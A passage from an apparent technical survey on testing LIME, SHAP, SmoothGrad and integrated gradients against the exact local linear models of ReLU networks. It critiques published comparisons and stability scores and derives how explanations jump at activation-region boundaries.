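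Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence of correctness. Sevillano-García and colleagues include it in their framework as a measure of robustness, but an explanation could score perfectly on it and still have the wrong sign. Disagreement is more informative. If all the samples share one local model, SmoothGrad averages identical gradients, and least squares on raw features recovers w exactly from any adequate set of samples. Variation between runs beyond rounding error therefore means that the samples include more than one local model or that the setup has another source of error, such as a penalty.

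To determine whether mixing linear regions causes the difference, the tester can start at the method's usual spread and halve it until every sample has the input's activation pattern. The result should then equal w. If it still differs, mixing isn't the reason, and the tester should look for a regularization penalty, a difference in units, a probability used in place of a logit, or a bug. The window shouldn't become so small that rounding error dominates. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding an output near 1 can change a slope measured across an interval of 10⁻⁵ by about 0.01.

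In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs*, Cong, Chu and colleagues (2019) doubted that shrinking the sampling distance could give exact answers. They pointed out that no fixed distance suits every input, because an input can be arbitrarily close to a boundary, and that a surrogate trained by gradient descent never fits perfectly. Neither objection is serious here, because the tester can calculate the distance to the boundary from the weights, and least squares has an exact solution.

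A useful extra check, based on Cong and colleagues' own method, OpenAPI, needs only the network's outputs. A linear model with two features has three unknowns, so it can fit any three points that aren't in a line. A fourth random point will almost never fit the same model unless all four points share the same local model. OpenAPI uses extra equations, like the one from the fourth point, to recover the exact slopes, and Cong and colleagues prove that it succeeds with probability 1.

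### When the average is the better answer

Shrinking the window shows whether a method can recover the exact slope, but the slope may not be what the user wants. Suppose a user is considering raising x2 by 0.4 from the input (1, 0.2). Extrapolating from the exact slope of 1 gives a rise of 0.4 in the output, but the output falls from 1.7 to 0.7. The average slope over that step is −2.5, which gives the correct change of −1. For a single planned change, it is simpler to run the network on the new input. An average is more useful for describing many possible changes of about that size.

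Measurement error can be another reason to average gradients. If a sensor reads x2 = 0.2 with a typical error of 0.05, the true input may be on either side of the boundary. SmoothGrad with noise of that size estimates the average slope over the inputs that could have produced the reading, provided those inputs were about equally likely before the measurement. The average should be reported with the spread of the gradients, since a mix of slopes of 1 and −3 can average to zero.

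*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a single local explanation of a complex function provides no information about the function unless one also knows that the function is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. It concludes that explanations need to include more than the values at one point. For a ReLU network, adding the boundary distance is enough, because together with w and b it determines the output at every point within that distance. An averaged explanation needs to include at least the window it describes and a measure of how well the linear model fits there.

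## Running the comparison, and what published comparisons found

Three studies have run LIME or SHAP alongside the exact local models of ReLU networks, and their results look contradictory. Barua and colleagues report close agreement, while Monke and colleagues report errors of thousands of per cent. Much of the conflict comes from the choice of reference and scores.

### From a trained network to a set of errors

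The tester first trains the network and records its architecture and its accuracy on training and test data. Low accuracy doesn't invalidate the reference. The Iris network of Monke and colleagues classified only 77% of flowers correctly, a low score for such an easy dataset, but an explanation of that network can still be right or wrong. Accuracy matters if the tester also compares explanations with the formula that generated the data, because a network that predicts badly hasn't learned that formula. Training several networks from different random starts is useful in case one has unusual regions.

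Next, the tester draws a few hundred test inputs at random, sets aside any with a pre-activation within rounding error of zero, and computes the boundary distance of the rest. For methods that sample around the input, it helps to group the inputs by the ratio of the sampling distance to the boundary distance. If the ratio is below 1 and the samples come from a bounded window, all the samples lie in the input's region, so a method that targets the slope should make almost no error. If the error in this group is still large, mixing between regions can't be the cause. For SHAP and integrated gradients, the tester can group inputs by whether the box or path between the baseline and the input stays in one region.

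The distance must be measured in the input space. Barua and colleagues also report boundary distances, but their printed formula divides each pre-activation by the length of the unit's own incoming weights, which is correct only in the first hidden layer. For g2 at (1, 0.2) in the example network, the formula gives 0.071, while the true distance is 0.05.

For LIME on raw features, the reference is the slope of the local linear model, and for SHAP it is the exact Shapley values computed from the same background data that SHAP uses. The reference and the explainer should describe the same logit.

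The tester then runs each explainer with about ten random seeds per input and scores each run and the average of the ten explanations. If the average scores much better than the single runs, sampling noise is a large part of the error. Confidence intervals should come from resampling the inputs, because the ten runs on one input aren't independent tests. The explainers account for nearly all the computing time. In Monke and colleagues' experiments, LIME took roughly 300 to 500 times as long as computing the exact contributions, and SHAP took 1,800 to 7,500 times as long.

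### What each score misses

At (1, 0.2), the exact slope of the example network is (3, 1). The table compares four possible explanations with that slope. The relative error is the length of the difference between the explanation and the exact slope, divided by the length of the exact slope.

| Explanation | Cosine similarity | Correct signs | Larger coefficient identified | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
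| (2.81, −0.45), line fitted in a window of half-width 0.2 | 0.89 | 1 of 2 | yes | 46% |
| (3, 0.375), half-width 0.1 | 0.98 | 2 of 2 | yes | 20% |
| (2.42, 0.81), half-width 0.05 with LIME's ridge penalty | 1.00 | 2 of 2 | yes | 19% |
| (1, 3), coefficients swapped | 0.60 | 2 of 2 | no | 89% |

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths, so it gives a perfect score to the explanation whose coefficients the ridge penalty shrank by a fifth. Large coefficients also dominate it, so the explanation with the wrong sign for x2 still scores 0.89.

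Sign agreement gives a coefficient of 0.001 the same weight as one of 100, so features whose exact coefficient is almost zero add noise to the score. The tester should exclude these features and report how many.

Rank correlation compares the order of the features and ignores how far apart their coefficients are. The tester has to choose between ranking by signed value and ranking by absolute value, and only absolute value makes sense if the question is which features matter most. Rank correlation is unreliable when coefficients are nearly tied. At (1, 0.6) the exact slope is (3, −3), so in a ranking by absolute value, an error of 0.01 in either coefficient decides which feature comes first.

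Top-k overlap is the share of the k most important features that appear in both lists. It ignores their order and everything below the cut-off. When there are few features, a list can easily score well by chance. With four features and k = 2, a random list gets 50% on average.

Relative error depends on both the direction and the length of the explanation, so it can't separate errors in one from errors in the other. In the table, mixing regions gives a relative error of about 20% in one row, and a penalty gives about the same error in another. The cosine similarity distinguishes the two cases. Both scores are undefined where the exact slope is zero, which happens in the example network wherever h1 and h2 are both off. For those inputs the tester should report the absolute error.

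### Two controls

A purely linear network makes a good positive control. The tester can remove the ReLUs and retrain, or add a constant to every hidden bias that is large enough to keep all the units on across the data. All the data then fall in a single region, so there are no different linear models to mix, and LIME and SHAP should both match their references. Any error beyond sampling noise comes from the set-up.

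This control resembles the white-box tests on logistic regression that Akhavan Rahnama discusses and those of Carmichael and Scheirer on additive models. These tests can detect a faulty explainer or a mismatched reference, but not errors that arise near region boundaries.

Random attributions serve as a negative control, showing how an explanation that contains no information would score on each measure. If the random vectors point in every direction equally often, their cosine similarity with the reference averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d for d features. That is 0.5 for four features and 0.13 for 57. If the comparison ignores the signs of the attributions, chance scores are much higher. Two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75.

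A stricter negative control scores each explanation against the exact values for a different, randomly chosen input. An explainer that returned the same ranking of features for every input would easily beat random numbers, but it would score no better against the correct input's values than against another input's.

### Reproduced predictions and nearest neighbours

In 2018, Chu and colleagues compared LIME with OpenBox on their two pairs of clothing categories. LIME was too slow to explain all 6,000 test images of each pair within 24 hours, so they sampled 600 from each.

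The first test compared the predicted probability from each method's linear model with the network's own. OpenBox matched the network on every image. LIME was slightly off for ankle boots and bags, and far off for coats and pullovers, which are harder to tell apart. Some of LIME's predicted probabilities were below 0 or above 1.

LIME's linear model fitted badly, but the reason is less clear. Chu and colleagues attribute the larger errors on coats and pullovers to a more complicated decision boundary. LIME was also fitting a linear function to a probability, which no linear function can match exactly, even inside a single region. OpenBox fits the logits exactly and then applies the softmax, so fitting LIME to the logit would have been a fairer test.

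Reproducing a prediction is also weak evidence that the coefficients are right. For the example network at (1, 0.2), the line fitted in a window of half-width 0.1 predicts 1.675, only 1.5% below the true output of 1.7. Its coefficient for x2 is 0.375, whereas the exact value is 1.

The other test was for consistency. For each image, Chu and colleagues found the most similar other image and computed the cosine similarity between the two explanations. OpenBox's explanations were identical for about half of the images, because both images in the pair were in the same region. LIME's similarities were much lower. Chu and colleagues claim that they were lower for every image, but their plot sorts each method's results separately, so it shows only that LIME's scores were lower as a group.

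Consistency alone doesn't establish correctness, because an explainer that gave the same answer for every image would score a perfect 1. A more informative version would use the exact model to split the pairs of neighbours by whether they share a region, which would separate LIME's instability from the network's own changes. Neighbours in the same region have identical exact slopes, so if their LIME coefficients differ, at least one set departs from the slope. A difference between neighbours in separate regions may be correct. Comparing LIME's coefficients directly with the exact slopes would measure LIME's error, but the study doesn't report this comparison.

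### Agreement after averaging

In the most recent of the three studies, Barua and colleagues trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers on five tabular datasets. They averaged each feature's contribution over the test inputs and compared the resulting rankings with those from LIME and SHAP.

One of their scores was normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure from search engine evaluation that is higher when important items are near the top of a ranking. It was between 0.86 and 1.00 in every comparison, but short lists can have a high NDCG even when they are badly ordered. If four features have importances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, a ranking in exactly the reverse order still gets 0.75.

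The table gives Spearman rank correlation, a stricter measure, for the three-layer networks. The last two columns come from a separate test, in which Barua and colleagues explained 15 inputs from each dataset 50 times with different random seeds and measured how well the runs agreed.

| Dataset | Features | LIME and exact, averaged over inputs | SHAP and exact, averaged over inputs | Between LIME runs | Between SHAP runs |
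|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Wheat seeds | 7 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Phone sensors | 6 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Diabetes survey | 16 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Spam emails | 57 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.51 |

The perfect scores on Iris are weak evidence on their own, since a random ordering of four features is completely right one time in 24 on average. The spam results are more informative. LIME's averaged ranking correlates moderately with the exact one, but two runs of LIME on the same email produce rankings that barely agree.

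Averaging over many inputs removes much of the random error, so a decent global ranking can come from individual explanations that are close to useless. Disagreement between runs also limits how accurate single explanations can be, because the average correlation between an explainer's runs and any fixed ranking can't exceed the square root of the average correlation between the runs. For LIME on spam, this limit is √0.094, or about 0.31, and for SHAP it is about 0.71. These limits account only for random error, so bias could make the actual correlations even lower. The exact method has no random step, so its perfect stability in the same test was guaranteed.

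Barua and colleagues also used t-tests to show that each method separates important from unimportant features. They compared the average importance of the top five features with that of the bottom five, or the top two with the bottom two for Iris. The test is circular because the ranking selects the groups, so random attributions would usually pass too. The groups can also overlap. The seeds data has seven features, so the top five and the bottom five share three.

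For the image datasets, the study counted activation regions but didn't run LIME or SHAP, so its evidence of agreement comes entirely from small tabular networks. When the network received the raw pixels of handwritten digits, almost every image was in its own region.

### The errors reported for RENTT

Monke and colleagues compared the exact contributions from RENTT with those from three local methods: LIME, SHAP and BreakDown. BreakDown switches the features to their actual values in a single order and records how the average output changes at each step. The comparison used two simple functions and seven real datasets, but the local methods ran out of memory on the largest dataset. Except on that dataset, the networks had hidden layers of eight and four units.

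Their relative error is the root-mean-square difference between two explanations, divided by the average size of both methods' values across the dataset. It ranged from 153% to 549% between RENTT and the three explainers on the regression tasks, and from 1,696% to 10,379% on the classification tasks. They conclude that common explanation methods fail to reproduce known ground truth.

That conclusion conflicts with one of their own experiments. They trained a network on the function 4·x1 + x2 + 0.001·x3, which it learned almost perfectly, so the experiment amounts to a positive control. SHAP and BreakDown explained the network correctly, since their contributions differed from the exact ones only through the choice of baseline. Both methods were still scored as wrong because the baseline dominated the error, and the feature rankings of RENTT and the other methods showed no clear agreement.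 The fault in this experiment therefore lies in the reference or the score.

The cause is the difference in baseline, which Monke and colleagues chose not to correct. RENTT measures from zero and SHAP from the average output. Suppose the three features are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and SHAP is exact. The two explanations of any input then differ by (2, 0.5, 0.0005), a root-mean-square difference of 1.19. The values average 0.83 in size for RENTT and 0.42 for SHAP, or 0.63 across both. The relative error is therefore 1.19/0.63, or about 190%, even though both explanations are correct.

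So a disagreement at the lower end of the range for the regression tasks can arise without any approximation error. The published scores are not enough to determine how much of the 549% at the upper end comes from differences in definition.

The reported classification errors also exceed the maximum possible value. With d features, a relative error of this kind can't average more than 200·√d per cent, a limit it reaches when both methods give all the credit to the same feature but with opposite signs. The limit is 400% for Iris (four features), 490% for the car evaluation data (six) and 721% for the wine data (13). The errors reported for the car data run from 8,099% to 10,379%, and even the lowest figure for any classification task is more than twice the highest of these limits.

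The calculation must therefore have used a different denominator from the one in the definition. Monke and colleagues also describe the denominator as the mean importance, without specifying its size. If positive and negative values cancelled in that mean, the resulting percentages could be arbitrarily large. Whatever the reason, these percentages can't be used to estimate how wrong LIME and SHAP are.

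The units may also differ. RENTT's linear models leave out the softmax, and its average contribution for the buying price of a car is 6.43. This can't be a contribution to a probability, because a Shapley value for a probability always lies between −1 and 1. If LIME and SHAP explained probabilities, as is common for classifiers, the comparison was between different quantities.

These differences help reconcile the results of Monke and colleagues with those of Barua and colleagues. Both studies trained a network with hidden layers of eight and four units on Iris. Barua and colleagues standardised the features, so their contributions start from nearly the same baseline as SHAP's, and they converted them to the probability scale. The contributions of Monke and colleagues start from each feature's minimum. Barua and colleagues then compared average rankings, which hide many errors, while Monke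 and colleagues compared individual values, which a shift in the baseline changes directly.

The RENTT comparison of SHAP with BreakDown avoids the baseline problem because both methods measure from the average output. They give identical values when the function is a sum of separate terms for each feature. Their relative difference was almost zero on the absolute-value function and 0.04% on the linear function, but 37% on a diabetes regression dataset and at least 44% on every classification task. Some of this may be sampling noise, but BreakDown's reliance on a single order of features is a likely cause. This suggests that the networks trained on real data combine features in ways that no sum of separate terms can describe, so SHAP's values shouldn't be expected to equal those of the local linear model even with a matching baseline.

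### Global importance and squared coefficients

Monke and colleagues also tested two methods that rank features over a whole dataset. Shapley Effects divides up the variance of the model's output, and SAGE divides up its predictive power. In the linear function, the coefficients of x1 and x2 have a ratio of 4 to 1. Both methods gave x1 much more than four times the share of x2, which Monke and colleagues consider a misrepresentation.

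However, variance depends on the square of a coefficient. If x1 and x2 are independent and vary equally, x1 accounts for 16 times as much variance as x2. SAGE should also give a ratio of about 16 to 1 when the model is accurate and its predictive power is measured by squared error. The published values give ratios of about 17 to 1 for Shapley Effects and 20 to 1 for SAGE, so both methods were close to the correct ratio for what they measure.

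On the car data, Krippendorff's alpha between RENTT's ranking and those from Shapley Effects and SAGE was 0.005. Alpha measures agreement and is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. It was this low because RENTT's contributions were ranked by sign as well as size. Shapley Effects and SAGE ranked the safety rating first, while RENTT gave it −3.47, the lowest of the six values but the third largest in size. Ranking the same published values by size alone raises alpha to 0.42.

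RENTT's global score also weights every occupied region equally, however many inputs it holds, while the other two methods average over inputs. A fairer comparison would weight each region by the number of inputs in it.

### A network and its equivalent tree

RENTT converts a network into a decision tree with the same outputs, so Monke and colleagues could test whether an explainer gives equivalent models the same explanation. On the regression tasks, BreakDown's explanations of the network and the tree usually differed by less than 5%. On three classification tasks they differed by well over 200%, and the differences for LIME and SHAP also reached high values. Monke and colleagues concluded that the explanation methods depend on how a model is implemented.

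LIME, SHAP and BreakDown only submit inputs to a model and receive its outputs, so they have no access to its implementation. If both versions return the same outputs for every input submitted, the explanations must be the same, given the same random seed and background data. A large difference between the explanations means that the outputs differed for some input, or that the seeds or settings differed.

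Monke and colleagues suggest that the methods may be sensitive to classifiers' sharp decision boundaries, or that small average importances inflate the percentages. Both versions have the same boundaries, so sharp boundaries can't explain the result. Small averages can magnify sampling noise, but noise seems unlikely to explain the result for BreakDown, which was the most stable method on the regression tasks.

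BreakDown failed badly on Iris, wine quality and car evaluation, which all have at least three classes. On the diabetes classification task, the only one with two classes, its explanations of the network and the tree differed by 0.0005%. This may be because the code handled multiple classes differently for the network and the tree, for instance by explaining different classes or by applying the softmax to only one of the two models.

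Missing branches are another possible cause. RENTT builds only the branches that its data follow, but explainers submit altered inputs that may need branches it never built. New activation patterns can be common even among ordinary inputs. In the three-layer spam network of Barua and colleagues, 235 of the 507 patterns in the test data never occurred in training. To find the cause, a tester could save every input that an explainer submits and compare the two versions' outputs on it.

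### Reruns that would separate error from definition

To find out how much of the disagreement between SHAP and RENTT is real, a tester can split it into three parts:

SHAP − w_i x_i = (SHAP − exact Shapley value) + (exact Shapley value − w_i (x_i − r_i)) − w_i r_i

The first bracket is SHAP's estimation error. The second bracket comes from regions other than the one containing the input, and the last term is the effect of the baseline r. With a background dataset, r_i is the mean of feature i over that dataset.

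For the example network at (1, 0.9), RENTT's contributions would be (3, −2.7). The exact Shapley values, with (0.7, 0.4) as the baseline, are (0.6, −1.2). If SHAP returns exactly these, its values differ from RENTT's by (−2.4, 1.5). The baseline accounts for (−2.1, 1.2) of this difference, and other linear regions account for (−0.3, 0.3). A direct comparison would make SHAP look badly wrong, although its estimation error is zero.

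The same calculation is feasible for all the datasets on which Monke and colleagues ran the local explainers. The wine data require the most computation, because 13 features have 8,192 combinations. With about 142 training examples as the background, each explained input needs roughly 1.2 million forward passes, which is manageable for a network with 12 hidden units. For the classifiers, the exact values and the SHAP values should be computed for the same logit.

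If SHAP matches the exact Shapley values in this rerun, its share of the reported failure came from a difference in definition. If an error remains but shrinks as SHAP draws more samples, the original run used too few. If the error doesn't shrink, that points to a fault in the software or the set-up. The middle term would also be worth reporting, because it measures how much of a correct SHAP value comes from parts of the network that the local model doesn't describe.

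LIME needs a separate rerun because Monke and colleagues left its default binning on, so its coefficients estimated neither w_i x_i nor the slope. The tester should explain the logit using raw features and a negligible penalty, then compare the coefficients with w at several window widths. Some error will almost certainly remain at LIME's usual sampling distances because wide windows cross multiple linear regions, but the published scores don't show how large that error is.

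## Why explanations jump at region boundaries, and how to test for it

Chu and colleagues compared the explanations of similar images and found that LIME's often differed. Some of those differences may have been correct, because inputs in different activation regions can have different exact slopes, however close together they are. When an explanation changes between nearby inputs, a tester therefore needs to know how much it should have changed, which the network's weights determine.

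### The slope-jump formula

Take two neighbouring regions A and B that share a face, with exact local models w_A·x + b_A and w_B·x + b_B. Because the network's output is continuous, the two models must agree at every point of the face. If p and q are two such points, subtracting the equation at q from the equation at p gives

(w_A − w_B)·(p − q) = 0

The difference between the slopes is therefore perpendicular to every direction within the face, so it must be a multiple of the face's normal.

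To find the multiple, suppose that only unit i switches at the face, and that its pre-activation there is z_i = n_i·x + c_i. Let v_i be the output's sensitivity to the unit, which is the sum of the weight products along its paths to the output. Close to the face, the output is

f(x) = w_off·x + b_off + v_i · ReLU(z_i)

The last term is zero on one side and v_i (n_i·x + c_i) on the other, so

w_on − w_off = v_i n_i

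b_on − b_off = v_i c_i

*On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks* (Huang, 2026) proves an equivalent formula. If several units share the same boundary, their jumps combine. *The Geometry of Limits in ReLU Function Spaces* (2026) proves a related result for a thin region between two others. If that region shrinks to nothing, the jumps on its two sides add up to a single jump.

We can check the formula where g2 switches on in the example network, at (1, 0.25). Here v = −2, n = (0, 2) and c = −0.5, so the slope should change by (0, −4) and the constant by 1. The exact local model changes from 3·x1 + x2 − 1.5 to 3·x1 − 3·x2 − 0.5, which matches. The coefficient of x1 stays the same because the boundary is parallel to the x1 axis.

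If v_i is zero, the slope doesn't jump. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) assumes that two regions whose patterns differ in one unit always have different slopes, and says this holds for all weights outside a set of zero volume. This is true for exact cancellations, but not for units whose paths to the output are all blocked by units that are off, because those paths can stay blocked when the weights change slightly.

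### Two inputs 0.028 apart

At (0.81, 0.79), all four units of the example network are on. At (0.79, 0.81), h1 is off and the other three are on.

| | (0.81, 0.79) | (0.79, 0.81) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | −0.44 | −0.50 |
| Slope | (3, −3) | (0, 0) |
| Gradient times input | (2.43, −2.37) | (0, 0) |

The path from h1 through g1 has weight 1, and the path through g2 has weight (−1)·(−2) = 2, so v = 3. The gradient of h1's pre-activation is n = (1, −1). The formula gives a jump of (3, −3), which is the entire slope. An explanation that is correct at both inputs must assign the two features large, opposite effects at the first input and no effect at the second.

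Moving the inputs closer together shrinks the change in the output, but not the change in the slope. The table uses the pair (0.8 + t, 0.8 − t) and (0.8 − t, 0.8 + t), which is the pair above when t = 0.01.

| t | Distance | Change in output | Length of the change in slope | Change in slope ÷ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.028 | 0.06 | 4.24 | 150 |
| 0.001 | 0.0028 | 0.006 | 4.24 | 1,500 |
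| 0.0001 | 0.00028 | 0.0006 | 4.24 | 15,000 |

If f is a logit, the probability falls only from 0.39 to 0.38 between the two original inputs and the predicted class stays the same, but the gradient of the probability jumps from about (0.71, −0.71) to (0, 0).

The gradient of any smooth function of the output jumps by v_i n_i times that function's derivative with respect to the output at the boundary, so the jump disappears if that derivative is zero there. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) gives an example with the network y = ReLU(x). Under the loss ½(y − 1)², the gradient at x = 0 is 0 from the left and −1 from the right. Under the loss ½y², it is 0 from both sides. A tester who explains a loss instead of a logit may therefore miss a jump in the logit's gradient.

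### Which explanations should jump

Shapley values from a fixed baseline depend only on the network's outputs, so they are continuous too. With the origin as baseline, they are (0.735, −0.875) at (0.81, 0.79) and (0.695, −0.895) at (0.79, 0.81). *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) proves a bound on how fast they can change, based on how fast the output can change. The example network's steepest slope is 4.24, so the bound for this pair is 0.34. The actual change has length 0.045. If SHAP's values jump between inputs this close while the background data stays the same, the cause is sampling error or a fault in the set-up.

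Integrated gradients also usually changes gradually, because moving the input slightly only changes how much of the path lies in each region. But with the origin as baseline, it gives (1.78, −1.92) at the first input and (−0.10, −0.10) at the second. The boundary of h1, the line x1 = x2, passes through the origin, so h1 is on along the whole path to one input and off along the whole path to the other. With the baseline (0.7, 0.4), both paths start on the same side of the boundary, and the contributions change only from (0.33, −1.17) to (0.25, −1.15). Every first-layer unit without a bias has a boundary through the zero input, so such jumps are a particular risk with a zero baseline.

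Some explanations jump even where the network's local linear model stays the same. With LIME's default binning, the coefficient of x1 for the linear function 3·x1 − 3·x2 − 0.5 was about −0.8 in one bin and 0.8 in the next. Moving x1 from 0.79 to 0.81 crosses the edge between those bins and reverses the coefficient's sign, although the function's slope in x1 is 3 on both sides. Repeating LIME with other random seeds wouldn't reveal the problem, because every run makes the same jump.

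### Fragile interpretations

Researchers noticed these sudden changes in image classifiers before they could clearly explain what caused them. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, call an interpretation fragile if someone can alter an image so that it looks the same and keeps its label but gets a substantially different explanation. They tested the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a reference input back through the layers. Their main experiment used 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and SqueezeNet, a small network.

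Deliberate attacks changed the explanations most, but random noise also changed them a great deal. Ghorbani and colleagues raised or lowered each pixel value by 8, choosing the direction at random. For all three methods, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three to attack.

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the difference to the network, because the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both images. They reject many readers' conclusion that the result is evidence against the explanation methods. For the plain gradient of a logit in a ReLU network, they are exactly right. Computing this gradient involves no sampling, so apart from rounding, any change in it is a change in the network's exact slope. The 30% figure for that method therefore measures a property of SqueezeNet rather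 than an explainer's error.

The attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues search for a better perturbation by following the gradient of the difference between two explanations. In a ReLU network that gradient is zero, because a tiny step leaves the slope unchanged. They explain in a footnote that they had to compute the attacks on a smoothed copy of the network. The resulting images also worked against the original.

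The same difficulty limits their theoretical analysis, which estimates the change in the gradient from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For a ReLU network's logit, the Hessian is zero inside every region, so the estimate is always zero. The gradient changes only at the boundaries, where the Hessian doesn't exist. The slope-jump formula applies directly to the original network rather than to the smoothed one their analysis describes.

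### The local Lipschitz measure

A year later, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a way to score stability. For an explanation E(x), they compute

L(x) = max ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

over all inputs x′ within a chosen distance of x. This is a local version of the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between the change in a function's value and the change in its input. A lower score means a more stable explanation. For data with categories instead of continuous features, they take the maximum over nearby examples in the test set.

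They applied the score to LIME, SHAP and five other methods. Small perturbations of handwritten digits considerably changed the explanations from all seven, and LIME's changed most. In a photograph of a dog, an almost invisible change left the predicted probability at 0.73 but produced a very different gradient map. In a two-feature demonstration, LIME and SHAP gave fairly stable explanations for a linear classifier but unstable ones for a neural network, which suggests that at least some of the instability came from the network.

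For the exact slope of a ReLU network, the score depends almost entirely on the distance to the boundary. If the nearest boundary is outside the search area, the score is zero. If exactly one boundary where the slope jumps is inside it, the worst case is a point just across that boundary, and the score is |v_i|·‖n_i‖² / |z_i|. With the search distance of 0.1 that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used, the exact slope of the example network scores 0 at (1, 0.6) and 3 × 2 / 0.02 = 300 at (0.81, 0.79), although the explanation is equally correct at both inputs.

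The next table shows what happens if a tester ranks explainers by stability alone. The last column is the ratio from the Lipschitz measure for this one pair of inputs. The values for the fitted line and SmoothGrad assume unlimited samples.

| Explanation | At (0.81, 0.79) | At (0.79, 0.81) | Change ÷ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact slope | (3, −3) | (0, 0) | 150 |
| SmoothGrad, standard deviation 0.05 | (1.83, −1.83) | (1.17, −1.17) | 33 |
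| Line fitted in a window of half-width 0.1 | (1.80, −1.80) | (1.20, −1.20) | 30 |
| The same vector for every input | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |

The constant explanation ranks first even though it ignores the network, and the only explanation that is right at both inputs ranks last. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) made the same point about constant explanations, and noted that some instability comes from the classifier. SmoothGrad does better than the exact slope here because averaging spreads the jump over the width of the noise. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad's Lipschitz constant is at most the largest gradient norm divided by twice the standard deviation of the noise. Doubling that standard deviation halves the bound, even if the wider average doesn't describe the input any better.

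There is some experimental evidence that ranking explainers by robustness can favor less accurate ones. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested three explainers on logistic regression and naive Bayes, two simple models whose correct explanations are known. LIME was the least robust of the three but also the most accurate.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola asked whether an explanation should be robust if the model isn't, and answered that it depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone who wants to trace an output back to its inputs, for example to debug a model, should accept the model's unstable behaviour as part of the explanation. Someone who wants to learn about the phenomenon behind the data should look for features that matter consistently. The distinction is sensible, but it means the score can't serve as a test of faithfulness.

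Stability can also conflict with usefulness. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that no single attribution method can in general be robust and also always point users towards changes that would get them the decision they want. Suppose, for example, that a lender uses a single feature x and approves applicants whose x is below 0 or above 1. An applicant at 0.1 should lower x and one at 0.9 should raise it, so a continuous explanation must be zero somewhere between them, where it gives the applicant no direction. One remedy Fokkema and colleagues discuss is to return several attributions for one input. At a region boundary, these would naturally be the slopes on the two sides.

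### Why smoothness assumptions fail

*Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning* (Katende, 2025) proves that no constant L can limit the change in slope across ReLU boundaries to L times the distance between two points, so assuming such a limit can't guarantee stability. The theorem concerns training, where the gradient is taken with respect to the weights, but the argument carries over to inputs.

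Katende uses one unit, ReLU(wx + b), with a squared loss and a non-zero target y, and compares two settings of w and b on opposite sides of the boundary wx + b = 0. As the two settings approach each other, the gradient of the loss stays zero on one side and tends to a fixed non-zero vector on the other. The change in gradient divided by the distance between the settings therefore grows without limit, so no finite Lipschitz constant L is large enough.

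For explanations, consider the slope at two inputs directly across a region boundary from each other, each at distance ε from it. The slope changes by v_i n_i over a distance of 2ε, so the ratio of slope change to distance is ‖v_i n_i‖ / (2ε). If v_i isn't zero, this ratio also grows without limit as ε shrinks. L = 0 is therefore enough to bound the ratio inside a single region, but no finite L bounds it over an area that contains a boundary where the slope jumps.

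Deeper ReLU networks are generally not piecewise affine in their weights, because the output contains products of weights from different layers. Katende says they are, and uses this to extend his argument to deeper networks. *Branch Geometry and Finite-Radius Sensitivity of Hard-ReLU Training* (2026) corrects this and relies only on the network being piecewise smooth, which is enough for the gradient to jump. It also shows that the jump in the training gradient is normal to the surface where a unit switches, as it is for inputs.

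The theorem rules out a uniform guarantee, but Katende notes that this doesn't mean ReLU networks are unstable in practice. Small changes to an input far from every boundary leave the slope unchanged. Smooth approximations of ReLU have a finite L, but Katende proves that L grows without limit as they get closer to ReLU, so a bound for the approximation doesn't transfer to the original network.

### Later stability scores

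Several later measures try to account for the model's behaviour. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that the Lipschitz measure assumes the model behaves similarly on similar inputs. They argue that an explanation should vary where the model's behaviour does. They therefore divide the percentage change in the explanation by the percentage change in the input, the percentage change in the hidden units' outputs, or the change in the logits.

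The idea is right, but two of these three quantities shrink to zero at a region boundary, and the third may too. The step from (0.81, 0.79) to (0.79, 0.81) changes both coefficients of the exact slope by 100% and gives these scores.

| What the score divides by | Score of the exact slope |
|---|---|
| Change in the input | 40 |
| Change in the logit | 24 |
| Change in the first hidden layer | 1.4 |
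| Change in the second hidden layer | 52 |

Moving the inputs ten times closer to the boundary makes all of these scores about ten times worse, except the one for the first hidden layer. That score stays at 1.4 because h1 still falls by 100%, from a tiny positive number to zero. The result therefore depends heavily on which layer the tester picks. The scores are undefined for the reverse step because the exact slope at (0.79, 0.81) is zero, and a percentage change can't be calculated from zero.

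Agarwal and colleagues compared seven explanation methods, including random attributions as a control, on three datasets about credit, bail and income. SmoothGrad was the most stable on average when they measured change relative to the hidden units or the logits. We would expect this because SmoothGrad averages gradients, and it doesn't show that SmoothGrad's explanations were correct.

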